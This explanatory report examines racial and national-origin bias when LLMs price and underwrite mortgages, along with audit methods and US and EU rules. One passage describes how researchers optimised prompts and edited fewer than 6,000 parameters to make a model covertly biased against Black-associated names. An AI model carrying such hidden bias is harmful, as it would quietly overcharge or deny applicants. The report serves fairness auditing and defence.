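A model can treat every group alike and still be a bad underwriter, for instance by approving everybody. GPT-4 Turbo may also have charged Black applicants more because race predicts missed payments in a way the rest of the file does not capture. A lender could not legally use race even then, but the gap would look more like a calculated response to risk than an error. Checking either point requires data on real loans, including the prices lenders charged and which borrowers fell behind.

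### GPT-4 Turbo prices 1,000 real loans

Bowen and colleagues built such a sample by matching 2022 HMDA records to Freddie Mac loan records, which include credit scores and later payments. They matched on loan amount, interest rate, DTI, LTV, state and ZIP code, kept only unique matches, and picked 1,000 loans at random. GPT-4 Turbo then suggested an interest rate for each loan, given the borrower's true credit score but no information about race. Lenders had already granted all of these loans, so the sample can test the model's rates but not its approval decisions.

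The model's suggested rates were sensible. An increase of one standard deviation in credit score lowered the rate by 46 basis points, while the same increase in DTI raised it by 13 and in LTV by 11, in each case with the other two figures held constant. Together, the three figures explained 62% of the variation in the model's rates.

The model's rates are harder to compare with real ones, because mortgage rates rose from 3.22% to 6.42% during 2022 and the prompt included no information about the market. The researchers therefore used each loan's rate spread, the difference between its annual percentage rate and the average rate offered to good borrowers at the time. When a lender's spread was one percentage point higher, the model's rate was 0.55 points higher on average.

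The 0.55 figure is the slope of a fitted line, although Bowen and colleagues call it a strong correlation. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.4, so each set of prices accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch is due to information the model wasn't given. Credit score, DTI and LTV explain just 20% of the variation in the lenders' own spreads, so lenders must have been responding to a lot that the prompt left out.

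By September 2024, 9.7% of the borrowers had been at least 30 days late with a payment. The researchers checked how well the lender's spread, the model's rate and the credit score each predicted late payment.

| Predictors in the regression | Lender's spread | Model's rate | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's spread | +2.7 | | |
| Model's rate | | +5.9 | |
| Both prices | +0.3 | +5.7 | |
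| Credit score | | | −7.2 |
| All three | −0.2 | +1.3 | −6.3 |

*Change in the share of borrowers who fell behind, in percentage points, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.*

The model's rate predicts late payment better than the lender's price does, but it adds no statistically significant predictive power once the regression includes the credit score. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the model is good at inferring credit-relevant information from a limited prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model's rate reflects the credit score, which was in the prompt.

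The lenders' prices are also a weak benchmark here. Freddie Mac takes on most of the risk that these borrowers won't repay, so the lenders have less reason to price that risk precisely.

### The outcome test

Late payments also offer a way to test for discrimination, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work in the 1950s. For approvals, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A lender that cares only about profit approves everyone whose risk of default is below some cut-off.
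2. A prejudiced lender sets a stricter cut-off for Black applicants.
3. The riskiest Black borrowers it accepts are then safer than the riskiest white ones.
4. If Black borrowers near the cut-off default less often than white borrowers near the cut-off, the lender has been turning down profitable loans because of race.

The version for prices is simpler. If two groups default equally often and one pays more, the lender earns more from that group.

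Step 4 is the weak point because researchers can rarely tell which borrowers were near the cut-off, so they usually compare averages instead. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with a default risk of up to 10% and Black applicants with a risk of up to 6%. Of its 100 white borrowers, 80 have a risk of 2% and 20 have a risk of 10%, an average of 3.6%. Of its 100 Black borrowers, 50 have a risk of 2% and 50 have a risk of 6%, an average of 4%. Because the Black borrowers default more often, someone who ran the outcome test on these averages would wrongly conclude that the lender had favoured Black applicants.

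Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, give two more reasons for caution. Default is a poor measure of profit when the government guarantees most of the risk and some groups pay off their loans early more often than others. The test is also designed to detect prejudice that costs the lender money, so a lender that used race as an accurate predictor of default would pass it while breaking the law.

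Bowen and colleagues apply the idea to prices. They compare Black borrowers with the rest of the sample, first directly and then after accounting for credit score, DTI and LTV. They also rerun the prompts with each borrower's true race included.

| | Average gap | Gap after accounting for credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment (percentage points) | 1.1 (4.2) | −2.5 (4.3) |
| Lenders' rate spread (basis points) | 15 (8) | 3 (7) |
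| Model's rate, race not given (basis points) | 30 (9) | 6 (5) |
| Model's rate, race given (basis points) | 68 (11) | 43 (8) |

*Positive gaps mean more late payment or higher rates for Black borrowers. Standard errors are in brackets.*

Without race in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo behaved much like the lenders. Both charged Black borrowers more on average, and most of the gap disappeared after accounting for credit risk. With race in the prompt, a gap of 43 basis points remained after the same adjustment. Including race therefore added about 37 basis points, close to the 35 in the main experiment, even though that experiment used invented credit scores.

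Bowen and colleagues conclude that the extra charge is inconsistent with maximising profit, since Black borrowers were no more likely to fall behind. That is probably right, but the evidence on late payment is weak. The published averages imply that only about 55 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black, and that about six of them were ever late. The 95% interval for the average gap in late payment runs from about −7 to +9 percentage points, so a large difference in either direction can't be ruled out.

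In these regressions, a fall of one standard deviation in credit score adds 46 basis points to the model's rate and 6.9 percentage points to the chance of late payment. By the model's own standard, a premium of 43 basis points would therefore be justified if borrowers were about 6.5 points more likely to pay late. After accounting for credit risk, the interval for the real gap in late payment runs from −11 to +6 points, which only just excludes 6.5. A larger sample would narrow the interval and should be easy to get, since Freddie Mac publishes records on far more than 1,000 loans.

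The researchers also try to identify the kind of discrimination. Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, which uses race as a clue to risk, from animus, which is hostility. The gap with race disclosed falls from 68 to 43 basis points after accounting for credit risk, which Bowen and colleagues take as a sign that statistical discrimination plays some part. But the gap with race undisclosed falls by almost the same amount, 25 basis points. That fall reflects the Black borrowers' lower average credit scores, so it is little evidence of why the model reacts to race. It is also unclear what animus would mean for an LLM. A learned association between the word "Black" and worse loan terms would produce the same numbers.

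Because the sample holds only approved loans, none of this shows whether the model would turn down good Black borrowers.

### Human lenders' gaps

The lenders in this sample had a risk-adjusted gap of 3 basis points, but the standard error was too large to distinguish it from zero. Larger studies of human lending also find small gaps.

Bhutta and colleagues used confidential HMDA data from 2018 and 2019, which include credit scores and the recommendations of government-backed underwriting software. The software cannot use race or neighbourhood. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. But Black applicants' credit scores were more than 40 points lower on average, and the software recommended approval for them less often. After accounting for the software's recommendation, credit score, DTI, LTV and other risk factors, the gap in denial rates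 with white applicants was 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Even the remaining 1 to 2 points may not all be discrimination. The software doesn't use race, yet its recommendations still differed by race after the researchers accounted for everything in their data, so it must have used information they didn't have, such as applicants' savings. If lenders were responding to the same information, the unexplained gap should be larger at lenders with tougher standards.

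To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured each lender's strictness by how often it turned down white applicants with a given profile. Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps, and the most lenient had almost none. The strict lenders' loans also performed better than expected, which suggests that they were screening for real risk rather than using their strictness to discriminate.

Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained interest rate gaps of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or a dollar or two a month on a $200,000 loan. Popick's estimates, which Cook and Kazinnik use as their human benchmark, are higher, at 13.1 basis points on average and 6.5 after accounting for financial details. Bowen and colleagues also cite work by Hurtado and Sakong (2024), who found that applicants' observable characteristics explain most of the racial gap in approvals.

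Bhutta and colleagues define discrimination only as lenders treating applicants with the same observed risk differently, so their results don't show that lending is fair in a broader sense. They also found that minority borrowers got worse service, and they point out that gaps in credit scores may themselves come from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market.

Comparing these figures with the audits does not reliably show that GPT-4 Turbo, with its 35 basis points, is several times more biased than a human loan officer.

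- **Different people or the same file.** The human studies compare real Black and white applicants and try to adjust for the differences between them. Anything they fail to measure ends up in the gap. A paired audit has no such leftovers, because the two files are identical.
- **What the adjustment removes.** If a lender discourages Black customers from applying, or an appraiser undervalues their houses, the data already contain the damage. Adjusting for the recorded figures can then hide discrimination.
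- **The signal.** The 35 basis points come from a prompt with a line stating race. The gap was 10 with names and 6 with cities. How much a human lender knows about an applicant's race varies, and many applications are now online.
- **The sample.** Auditors choose their applications and credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues used only denied loans. The human averages cover everybody who applied or, for interest rates, everybody who got a loan.
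- **The choice of prices.** GPT-4 Turbo had to pick from a list in half-point steps and faced no competitors. A lender that adds half a point for no good reason may lose the customer.

A fair comparison would put the same applications through both lenders and models and run the same regression on the results. The matched Freddie Mac sample does this on a small scale for prices. The risk-adjusted gap was 3 basis points for lenders, 6 for the model when the prompt omitted race and 43 when the prompt included it. The estimates for lenders and for the model without race are too imprecise to rank. The gap with race included is clearly worse, though it comes from information that no lender should put in the prompt.

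### Conventional credit models are still better at ranking borrowers

Research comparing LLMs with conventional models gives lenders little reason to use an LLM for underwriting, especially if GPT-4 Turbo mostly repeats the credit score.

In experiments by Azime and colleagues, a logistic regression outperformed all ten LLMs when they received applications in the default JSON format. A few combinations of model and format did slightly better than the regression, such as Gemma 2 27B on the US data, although the researchers conclude that every LLM did worse. The regression had the advantage of training on 80% of each dataset, while the LLMs saw no past loans. But the researchers left the regression at its default settings, so a bank's own model would presumably be stronger.

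More recent comparisons mostly report the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares three small open-weight LLMs with LightGBM on about 396,000 personal loans from the online platform LendingClub. LightGBM combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) compares GPT-3.5 with a similar program, XGBoost, on 10,000 LendingClub loans. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) covers credit card default, and *V4FinBench* (2026) covers company bankruptcy.

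| Comparison | LLM | AUC | Conventional model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues | Best of three small models, no examples | 0.67 | LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Yang | GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 0.51 | XGBoost | 0.64 |
| Yang | GPT-3.5, elaborate prompt with a machine-learning prediction | 0.63 | XGBoost | 0.64 |
| Datta and Prahallad | LLM with a few examples | 0.72 | Random forest | 0.79 |
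| *V4FinBench* | Llama 3 8B with extra training | 0.83 | XGBoost | 0.995 |

The conventional model ranked borrowers better in every comparison. In the first, the LLMs' task was made easier because the 21 inputs included LendingClub's grade and interest rate for each loan, which already summarise the platform's view of the risk.

Yang's results show that GPT-3.5 estimated the overall level of risk poorly. About 12% of the borrowers defaulted, but the model predicted default for 1.7% of them when prompted to answer as the borrower and 36% when prompted to answer as a credit expert with the same information. Even with the expert prompt, the AUC was only 0.55. Most of the later improvement came after Yang added a machine-learning model's prediction to the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

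Yang also checked whether GPT-3.5 contributed anything beyond that prediction by finding the mix of the two forecasts that best matched the loans' actual returns. The best mix gave GPT-3.5 a weight of about 5%. This is statistically significant, so GPT-3.5 did add some information, but not much for a lender to rely on.

Datta and Prahallad report that the LLM had the highest recall (0.47) and the highest F1 score (0.50) of any single model. Both measures depend on the cutoff a model uses to separate good borrowers from bad ones, whereas the AUC depends only on the order in which it ranks them. A lender can easily change the cutoff, so the random forest's better ranking is more useful for this purpose.

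More training data does not seem to be enough to close the gap. In *V4FinBench*, Llama and XGBoost learned from the same company records, and XGBoost still scored far higher. XGBoost's near-perfect score at the shortest forecasting horizon suggests that the accounts made bankruptcy fairly obvious, which makes Llama's errors look worse.

Most of these LLMs are small or old, and a leading model from late 2026 would probably do better, though it is less clear that it would beat LightGBM. A table with 21 columns contains limited information about who will repay, and LightGBM, trained on hundreds of thousands of past loans, probably already uses most of it. An LLM's advantage should come from the parts of a loan file that don't fit in a table.

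### Questions about bank statements

*MortarBench*, a test from Columbia University and the mortgage software firm Tidalwave, has 47 questions based on ones that users had put to a working loan assistant. They include whether the payroll deposits match the employers named in the application and which deposits count as large. Each question comes with four invented loan files, making 188 cases. The researchers modelled the invented bank statements on summary statistics from 300 real ones, then edited each file to produce a known answer.

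An answer counts as an exact match only if it is completely right, so one extra transaction in a list makes it wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers added deposits from people with English, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names and asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin".

| Model | Exact match (%) | Flagged as foreign, English names (%) | Flagged as foreign, other names (%) |
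|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.0 | 0 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 0 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8 | 0 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.5 | 20 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.4 | 40 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5 | 30 | 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 32.3 | 20 | 62 |

*Some exact-match scores come from the published error rates. The last column averages five languages, each in its usual script.*

On average, the models flagged 15.7% of the deposits from people with English names and 74% of the others. The *MortarBench* project page still shows figures from an earlier version with three models, where the best score was 77.1% and the flagging rates were 13.3% and 77%.

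Most errors on transaction lists were extra items rather than missing ones. The researchers read 36 of Gemini's wrong answers and found misclassified transactions, such as a personal loan listed as "buy now, pay later", and gaps in knowledge, such as treating every wire transfer as international. Running the question again would not help much. When Gemini got a question wrong with one set of documents, it also got it wrong with a second set 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it got the question right the first time.

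The scores probably understate what these models can do. The standard prompt told them not to write out their reasoning, even though the task involves checking dozens of transactions against a form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than random guessing on the yes-or-no questions, which may point to a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers extracted answers.

A proposed fix called CRIT has the model rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and keeps only those rated 5. This raised Gemini's score to 80.5%, but the prompt also tells the model to write out its reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

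The result on names is harder to dismiss, though the headline figure exaggerates it, because Arabic or Chinese script is unusual on an American bank statement and a model could reasonably treat it as a hint of something foreign. The models flagged 92% of those deposits when the name was in its own script and 53% when the researchers wrote it in Latin letters, and GPT-5.5's rate fell from 70% to zero.

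Spanish names are a better test because they are very common in the United States and use the Latin alphabet. The models flagged half of them, about three times the rate for English names. Every deposit had a label that normally indicates a transfer through the US banking network, so there was no good reason to flag any of them. The test used only ten names per language, but a difference that large across seven models is unlikely to be chance.

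A flag would probably lead to a document request and some delay rather than a denial, and the name is that of the person who sent the money, not the applicant. But immigrants' families are more likely to have such names, and ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating by national origin. CRIT narrowed the average gap from 58 to 33 points, partly by flagging fewer deposits of every kind.

Tidalwave has a clear interest in these results, because poor scores for general models make its own product, SOLO, easier to sell. The company sells AI software for mortgage lenders, helped fund the research and employs four of the nine authors. One of them, Cheng Li, has the same name as a co-founder in Fortune's (2025) report on the company's $22 million funding round. An earlier test, Tidalwave and Columbia University's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026), reported an F1 score of 84.2 for SOLO,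 against 71.4 for plain Claude 4.5. A Tidalwave press release then advertised SOLO's score of 95% on compliance checks, on which the general model scored 42%.

That doesn't make the findings wrong, and *MortarBench* does not rank SOLO. The code and data are public, so anyone can rerun the questions without the ban on written reasoning. Nobody seems to have published scores for models released since.

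## What an audit must cover before a model decides

A paired audit begins with a finished application and ends with the model's answer. A lender also has to consider who applies, which tools produce the figures in the file, and what a loan officer does with the model's advice. Bias can enter at any of these points, where most of the audits described so far could not have detected it.

### Gaps that run through income and credit history

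Because both versions in a pair have the same finances, a paired audit can't detect a disparity that comes from those finances. Like the job-tenure rule described earlier, a model that denied everyone with a credit score below 700 would pass, even if it turned away far more Black applicants who would have repaid than white ones.

To find such a gap, the lender has to run the model on its real applicants and compare approval rates. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio:

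ratio = share of minority applicants approved / share of white applicants approved

In hiring, US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. That threshold works badly for mortgages because lenders approve most people. The 2023 denial rates given earlier, 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for white ones, imply an approval ratio of 83.4 / 94.2 = 0.89 if everyone else counts as approved. That is above the threshold, even though lenders were nearly three times as likely to deny a Black applicant as a white one. An auditor should therefore compare denial rates too.

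A low ratio doesn't show that the model is at fault, since the groups may differ in their risk of default. The lender next looks for another rule that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The lender's existing scoring system is an obvious candidate. If the LLM denies more Black applicants than that system did and predicts repayment no better, the lender would have trouble justifying the switch.

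### Before the application is complete

Some would-be borrowers never apply. Suppose 100 customers from each of two groups ask a lender's chatbot about a mortgage, and 70 in each group would qualify. Everyone in group A applies. In group B, the chatbot's less encouraging replies put off 10 people who would have qualified and 20 who wouldn't.

The lender then approves 70 of 100 applicants from group A (70%) and 60 of 70 from group B (86%). From its records, it appears to favour group B, yet 10 people in that group missed out on loans they could have had. An audit of the underwriting model would not test for this, but an auditor could do so by sending the chatbot pairs of enquiries under different names.

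The figures in the file can also be wrong before they reach the model. Most audits put income and LTV straight into the prompt, but a lender has to get them from payslips and bank statements. The models in *MortarBench* flagged deposits as possibly foreign far more often when they came from people with non-English names. If a lender excluded $20,000 of an applicant's $80,000 down payment because of such a flag, the loan needed for a $400,000 house would rise from $320,000 to $340,000, and the LTV from 80% to 85%. An audit that entered an LTV of 80% regardless of the names involved would miss this effect.

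The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* (2026) points out that *MortarBench* measured the flags but not what lenders did about them. The article advises estate agents to ask lenders who reviews an AI-generated flag before it affects the loan file. It also cites an August survey in which mortgage professionals expected document collection to become more automated, so this step probably deserves more testing than it gets.

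### The person who reviews the advice

Having a loan officer make the final decision is a weak safeguard against a model's biased recommendations, because the officer sees each application under only one name. The officer can notice that a recommended denial is harsh, but not that the model would have recommended approving the same application under another name.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about either government home improvement loans or pretrial detention. Some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. In the loan task, the estimate made people more cautious at any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the detention task, it made them more sensitive to increases in risk, which increased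 the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

The algorithm's advice therefore changed both people's estimates of the risk and how they weighed it. A lender that checked only the accuracy of the recommendations would have missed this.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deliberately biased advice on hiring rather than lending. They had 528 people screen résumés with help from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no advice or the advice favoured no race. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

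The 90% figure is a maximum, and people can easily go along with a recommendation when the candidates are about equally good. An experienced loan officer would probably question a denial for an applicant with a credit score of 790 and hardly any debt. But racial gaps in approvals arise mostly in borderline files, where the officer has much less reason to object. Neither experiment used loan officers or advice from an LLM, so it is still unclear how well loan officers would correct a model.

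Review can leave the final decisions less equal than the number of reversed denials suggests. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model denies only the minority version 60 times and only the white version 20 times. An officer who reversed half of these denials in each group would shrink the gap from 4 percentage points to 2. An officer who reversed 40% of them for minority applicants and 70% for white applicants would leave 36 and 6, a gap of 3 points. The second officer would have reversed almost as many denials as the first, 38 compared with 40, but removed only half as much of the gap.

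Testing this requires giving applications to loan officers as well as the model. An officer would remember seeing the same file under two names, so the lender has to show each version to a different, randomly chosen officer. This loses much of the advantage of pairing and makes the test far larger.

### A result from hiring

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to rate the suitability of candidates for teaching jobs at a large American public school district. They altered the application materials to imply different races and genders. The models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

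According to a partly AI-written summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, the researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, changing only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The gaps were often just a few percentage points. They persisted when the researchers described the district as predominantly white instead of diverse, changed the evaluation prompt, or removed the transcripts.

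Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the gaps come from later training meant to correct bias. If that is the cause, the developers have overcorrected, at least for this task. A lender could not defend even a small preference for women, because ECOA also protects men.

The same companies' models can also disadvantage Black mortgage applicants. Bowen and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and every one set higher interest rates for Black applicants. Their prompts stated race outright and asked for an interest rate, so the task is not the only difference. A lender cannot know in advance which of these differences matters for its own system.

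Robustness checks can strengthen an audit's result without showing that it applies elsewhere. In the hiring study, they show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or on the transcripts. But they cover only teaching jobs in one district, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers stress that a model may behave differently with another task, prompt or population.

The study also shows why auditors like changing names in otherwise identical files. The adverse impact ratio suggested some disparities, but the estimates were too imprecise to support strong conclusions because real candidates differ in many ways besides race, which adds noise. The ratings also only inform decisions, so a gap of a few percentage points might change nothing if the district interviewed nearly everyone, and quite a lot if it interviewed only the top few candidates.

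### How many applications are enough

Bowen and colleagues found an approval gap of 1.3 percentage points when names signalled race. Suppose a lender wants an audit with an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If p is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers, and g is the gap, the number of pairs it needs is roughly

n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − g²))² / g²

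The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With different answers in 3% of pairs, this gives

n = (1.96 × √0.03 + 0.84 × √(0.03 − 0.013²))² / 0.013² ≈ 1,390

In about 42 of those pairs the answers would differ, with roughly 30 going against the Black-associated name and 12 against the white-associated one.

Now suppose the lender compares two separate groups of applicants, with about 90% approved in each. It needs

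n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.013² ≈ 8,350

in each group, or 16,700 decisions. The paired audit needs 2,780, a sixth as many, because it removes the differences between applicants that have nothing to do with race.

A lender testing its loan officers would need a number of decisions closer to the larger figure. At ten minutes a file, 16,700 decisions would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of one person's full-time work. Adjusting for the applicants' finances would reduce the number somewhat, but testing the model would clearly still take less work than testing the officers.

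Noise also increases the number of pairs an audit needs. If the answers differed in 10% of pairs, the lender would need about 4,640 pairs. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on 21% of Han's invented cases with the randomness left on. At that rate, the lender would need about 9,700 pairs, or 19,400 decisions. Two separate groups would take 16,700 decisions, so pairing would no longer reduce the total. Halving the gap to 0.65 points also raises the requirement, from 1,390 pairs to nearly 5,600 when answers differ in 3% of pairs.

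### Groups, prompts and versions

These figures are for one comparison. Agarwal and colleagues tested three kinds of neighbourhood in five states, with four models and four prompts, which makes 240 tests of the denial decision alone. Even if no model had responded to the neighbourhood, a 5% threshold would have produced about 12 false positives.

They limited this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied separately to each set of 15 tests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/15, the second with 0.05 × 2/15, and so on. The last p-value that falls below its limit counts as significant, along with every smaller one. When many gaps are real, the procedure misses few that a 0.05 cutoff would catch. But if only one of the 15 gaps is real, its p-value may have to be as low as 0.0033 to count as significant.

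Detecting a 1.3-point gap at that stricter level takes about 2,530 pairs. Fifteen groups would need about 38,000 pairs, and testing them with four prompts on four models would require 1.2 million answers. A lender needs far fewer answers because it has to test only the model and prompt it plans to use. Leaving out groups is harder to justify, because an average across all states might hide a serious problem in one of them.

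There may also be too few real applications from some groups. Agarwal and colleagues had only 44 pairs for Black neighbourhoods in California. Under the exact form of McNemar's test, the result would be significant only if the model changed at least six of those decisions, all in the same direction. That is a gap of nearly 14 percentage points, even without correcting for multiple tests. Finding no significant gap in such a small group is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the group equally, and an audit should report the range of gaps it could not rule out. The lender could also write more applications for the small groups, though these would be somewhat less realistic.

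Each new model version or prompt needs its own audit, because earlier audits found that changing either can alter the size or even the direction of a gap. Deliberate tampering is another risk. Tripathy and Buckmann had one LLM repeatedly revise the mortgage prompt given to another. It found wordings that made Gemma 3 12B significantly biased against Black-associated names without explicitly asking for bias. They also trained the model to be consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. Few lenders would do this on purpose, but a lender that buys a customised model should audit the version it receives rather than rely on the original developer's results.

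### What Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae require

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not lend directly to home buyers, but a lender that breaks their rules may lose the ability to sell them its loans. Their AI requirements therefore have more force than most official guidance, and also apply to lenders that aren't banks.

Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16*, issued on 3 December 2025, announced a governance framework for AI and machine learning that took effect on 3 March 2026. The detailed rules, in section 1302.8 of Freddie Mac's guide for lenders, require continuing checks for bias, worsening performance and security problems, as well as regular internal and external audits, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*. Senior managers must approve the lender's AI policies. The lender must also indemnify Freddie Mac against certain losses connected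 with the lender's use of AI.

Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is much shorter. The letter, dated 8 April, requires lenders to have written policies for managing the risks of AI, with a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. Lenders must hold their vendors to standards at least as protective. If Fannie Mae asks, lenders must disclose what kinds of AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards. These requirements took effect in August, and Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October.

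The April letter calls for "trustworthy and ethical" AI but doesn't mention a test for bias. A lender could have excellent policies, review them every year and never run a matched-pair test. Freddie Mac's rules are more likely to uncover a racial gap because they require monitoring for bias, although a lender that monitored only approvals could still miss a gap in interest rates.

### What US bank regulators expect

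Banks have had official guidance on managing the risks of their models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The new guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, and agentic AI, which can take actions itself. The agencies' reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

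The guidance therefore covers only part of a hybrid system, because it applies to the conventional scoring model but not to the LLM that supplies its inputs. This division is awkward given what *MortarBench* found about names on deposits.

A separate OCC (2026) framework for examiners fills some of the gap. It lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review and, following an executive order, uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, not on how sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, an LLM that could deny a mortgage would need strong controls even if it were small and simple.

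The OCC's framework distinguishes between a person who approves each output before the bank uses it and a person who watches the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and that monitoring may cover rare but serious failures as well as average performance. These are sensible responses to the problems audits have found, but the framework creates no requirements for banks.

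Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many lenders will face these questions before they face the OCC's.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. The rules for systems that do this were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk obligations.

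Providers must examine their data for possible bias, and their systems must be suitably accurate and robust. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, a weakness that Wilson and colleagues found.

The Omnibus also broadened the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. A lender can't calculate an adverse impact ratio by ethnicity without knowing its applicants' ethnicity. US mortgage lenders collect this data for HMDA, but European lenders often have no such records. A paired audit doesn't need them because the auditor chooses the names.

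The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its credit-scoring category, which probably leaves a gap for document tools. The provider of a tool that flags suspicious deposits might argue that the high-risk rules don't apply, even if the flags affect who gets a loan.

### Which failures the rules would catch

| Failure | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae | OCC examiner framework | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
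|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in approvals on identical files | Likely | Only if the lender chooses to test | If the examiner asks | Likely |
| Racial gap in interest rates | If monitoring includes prices | Only if the lender chooses to test | If the examiner asks | Doubtful for a tool that only sets prices |
| Biased flags from a document tool | Likely | Only if the lender or vendor tests | If the examiner asks | Doubtful for fraud tools |
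| New gap after a model update | Likely | Possibly, at the annual review | Possibly | Likely |
| Officers who follow biased advice | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly |
| Invented reasons for denial | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly |

*Estimates based on what each set of rules asks for. The April 2026 model-risk guidance is not in the table because it excludes LLMs.*

"Likely" is accurate only if the lender runs a competent test. A lender could satisfy a general duty to monitor for bias by checking approval rates once a year, but that check would miss most of what the mortgage audits found. The rules also don't specify how large a gap is acceptable or how many applications a test must include. With 200 pairs, a lender would usually fail to detect a real gap of 1.3 points.

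The existing duty to give accurate reasons for a denial protects against invented reasons better than any of the AI rules do. Nothing in the table clearly requires the tests of internal activations that Tripathy and Buckmann recommend, which seems reasonable for now because those tests are still so uncertain.

### Lighter or stricter testing

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. There is a decent case for this. A full set of subgroup tests costs a small lender about as much as a large one, so strict rules could push small lenders towards a few big vendors. Many uses of an LLM, such as summarising a policy manual for staff, also have little effect on applicants and don't need a fairness audit.

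Avoiding models can also harm borrowers. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, argues that the old guidance aimed to prevent the use of bad models, while the new version also recognises the risk of not using models. If an LLM would approve good borrowers whom a conventional system rejects, delaying it a year for extra testing means wrongly denying those borrowers for another year. The article suggests that the agencies may have left out generative AI because it changes too fast for a fixed framework. A rule written for the models of early 2024 might have required lenders to test only stated race, and would already look outdated.

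The same article says this does not mean banks can do nothing. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

The best argument for stricter rules is that applicants can't detect the problem. Someone who pays an extra 35 basis points never sees the rate the same application would have received if the applicant were of another race. Applicants normally rely on regulators and lawsuits to uncover such patterns, and the removal of disparate-impact liability from the ECOA rules has weakened both. Voluntary testing is a poor substitute because a lender that finds a gap creates evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test.

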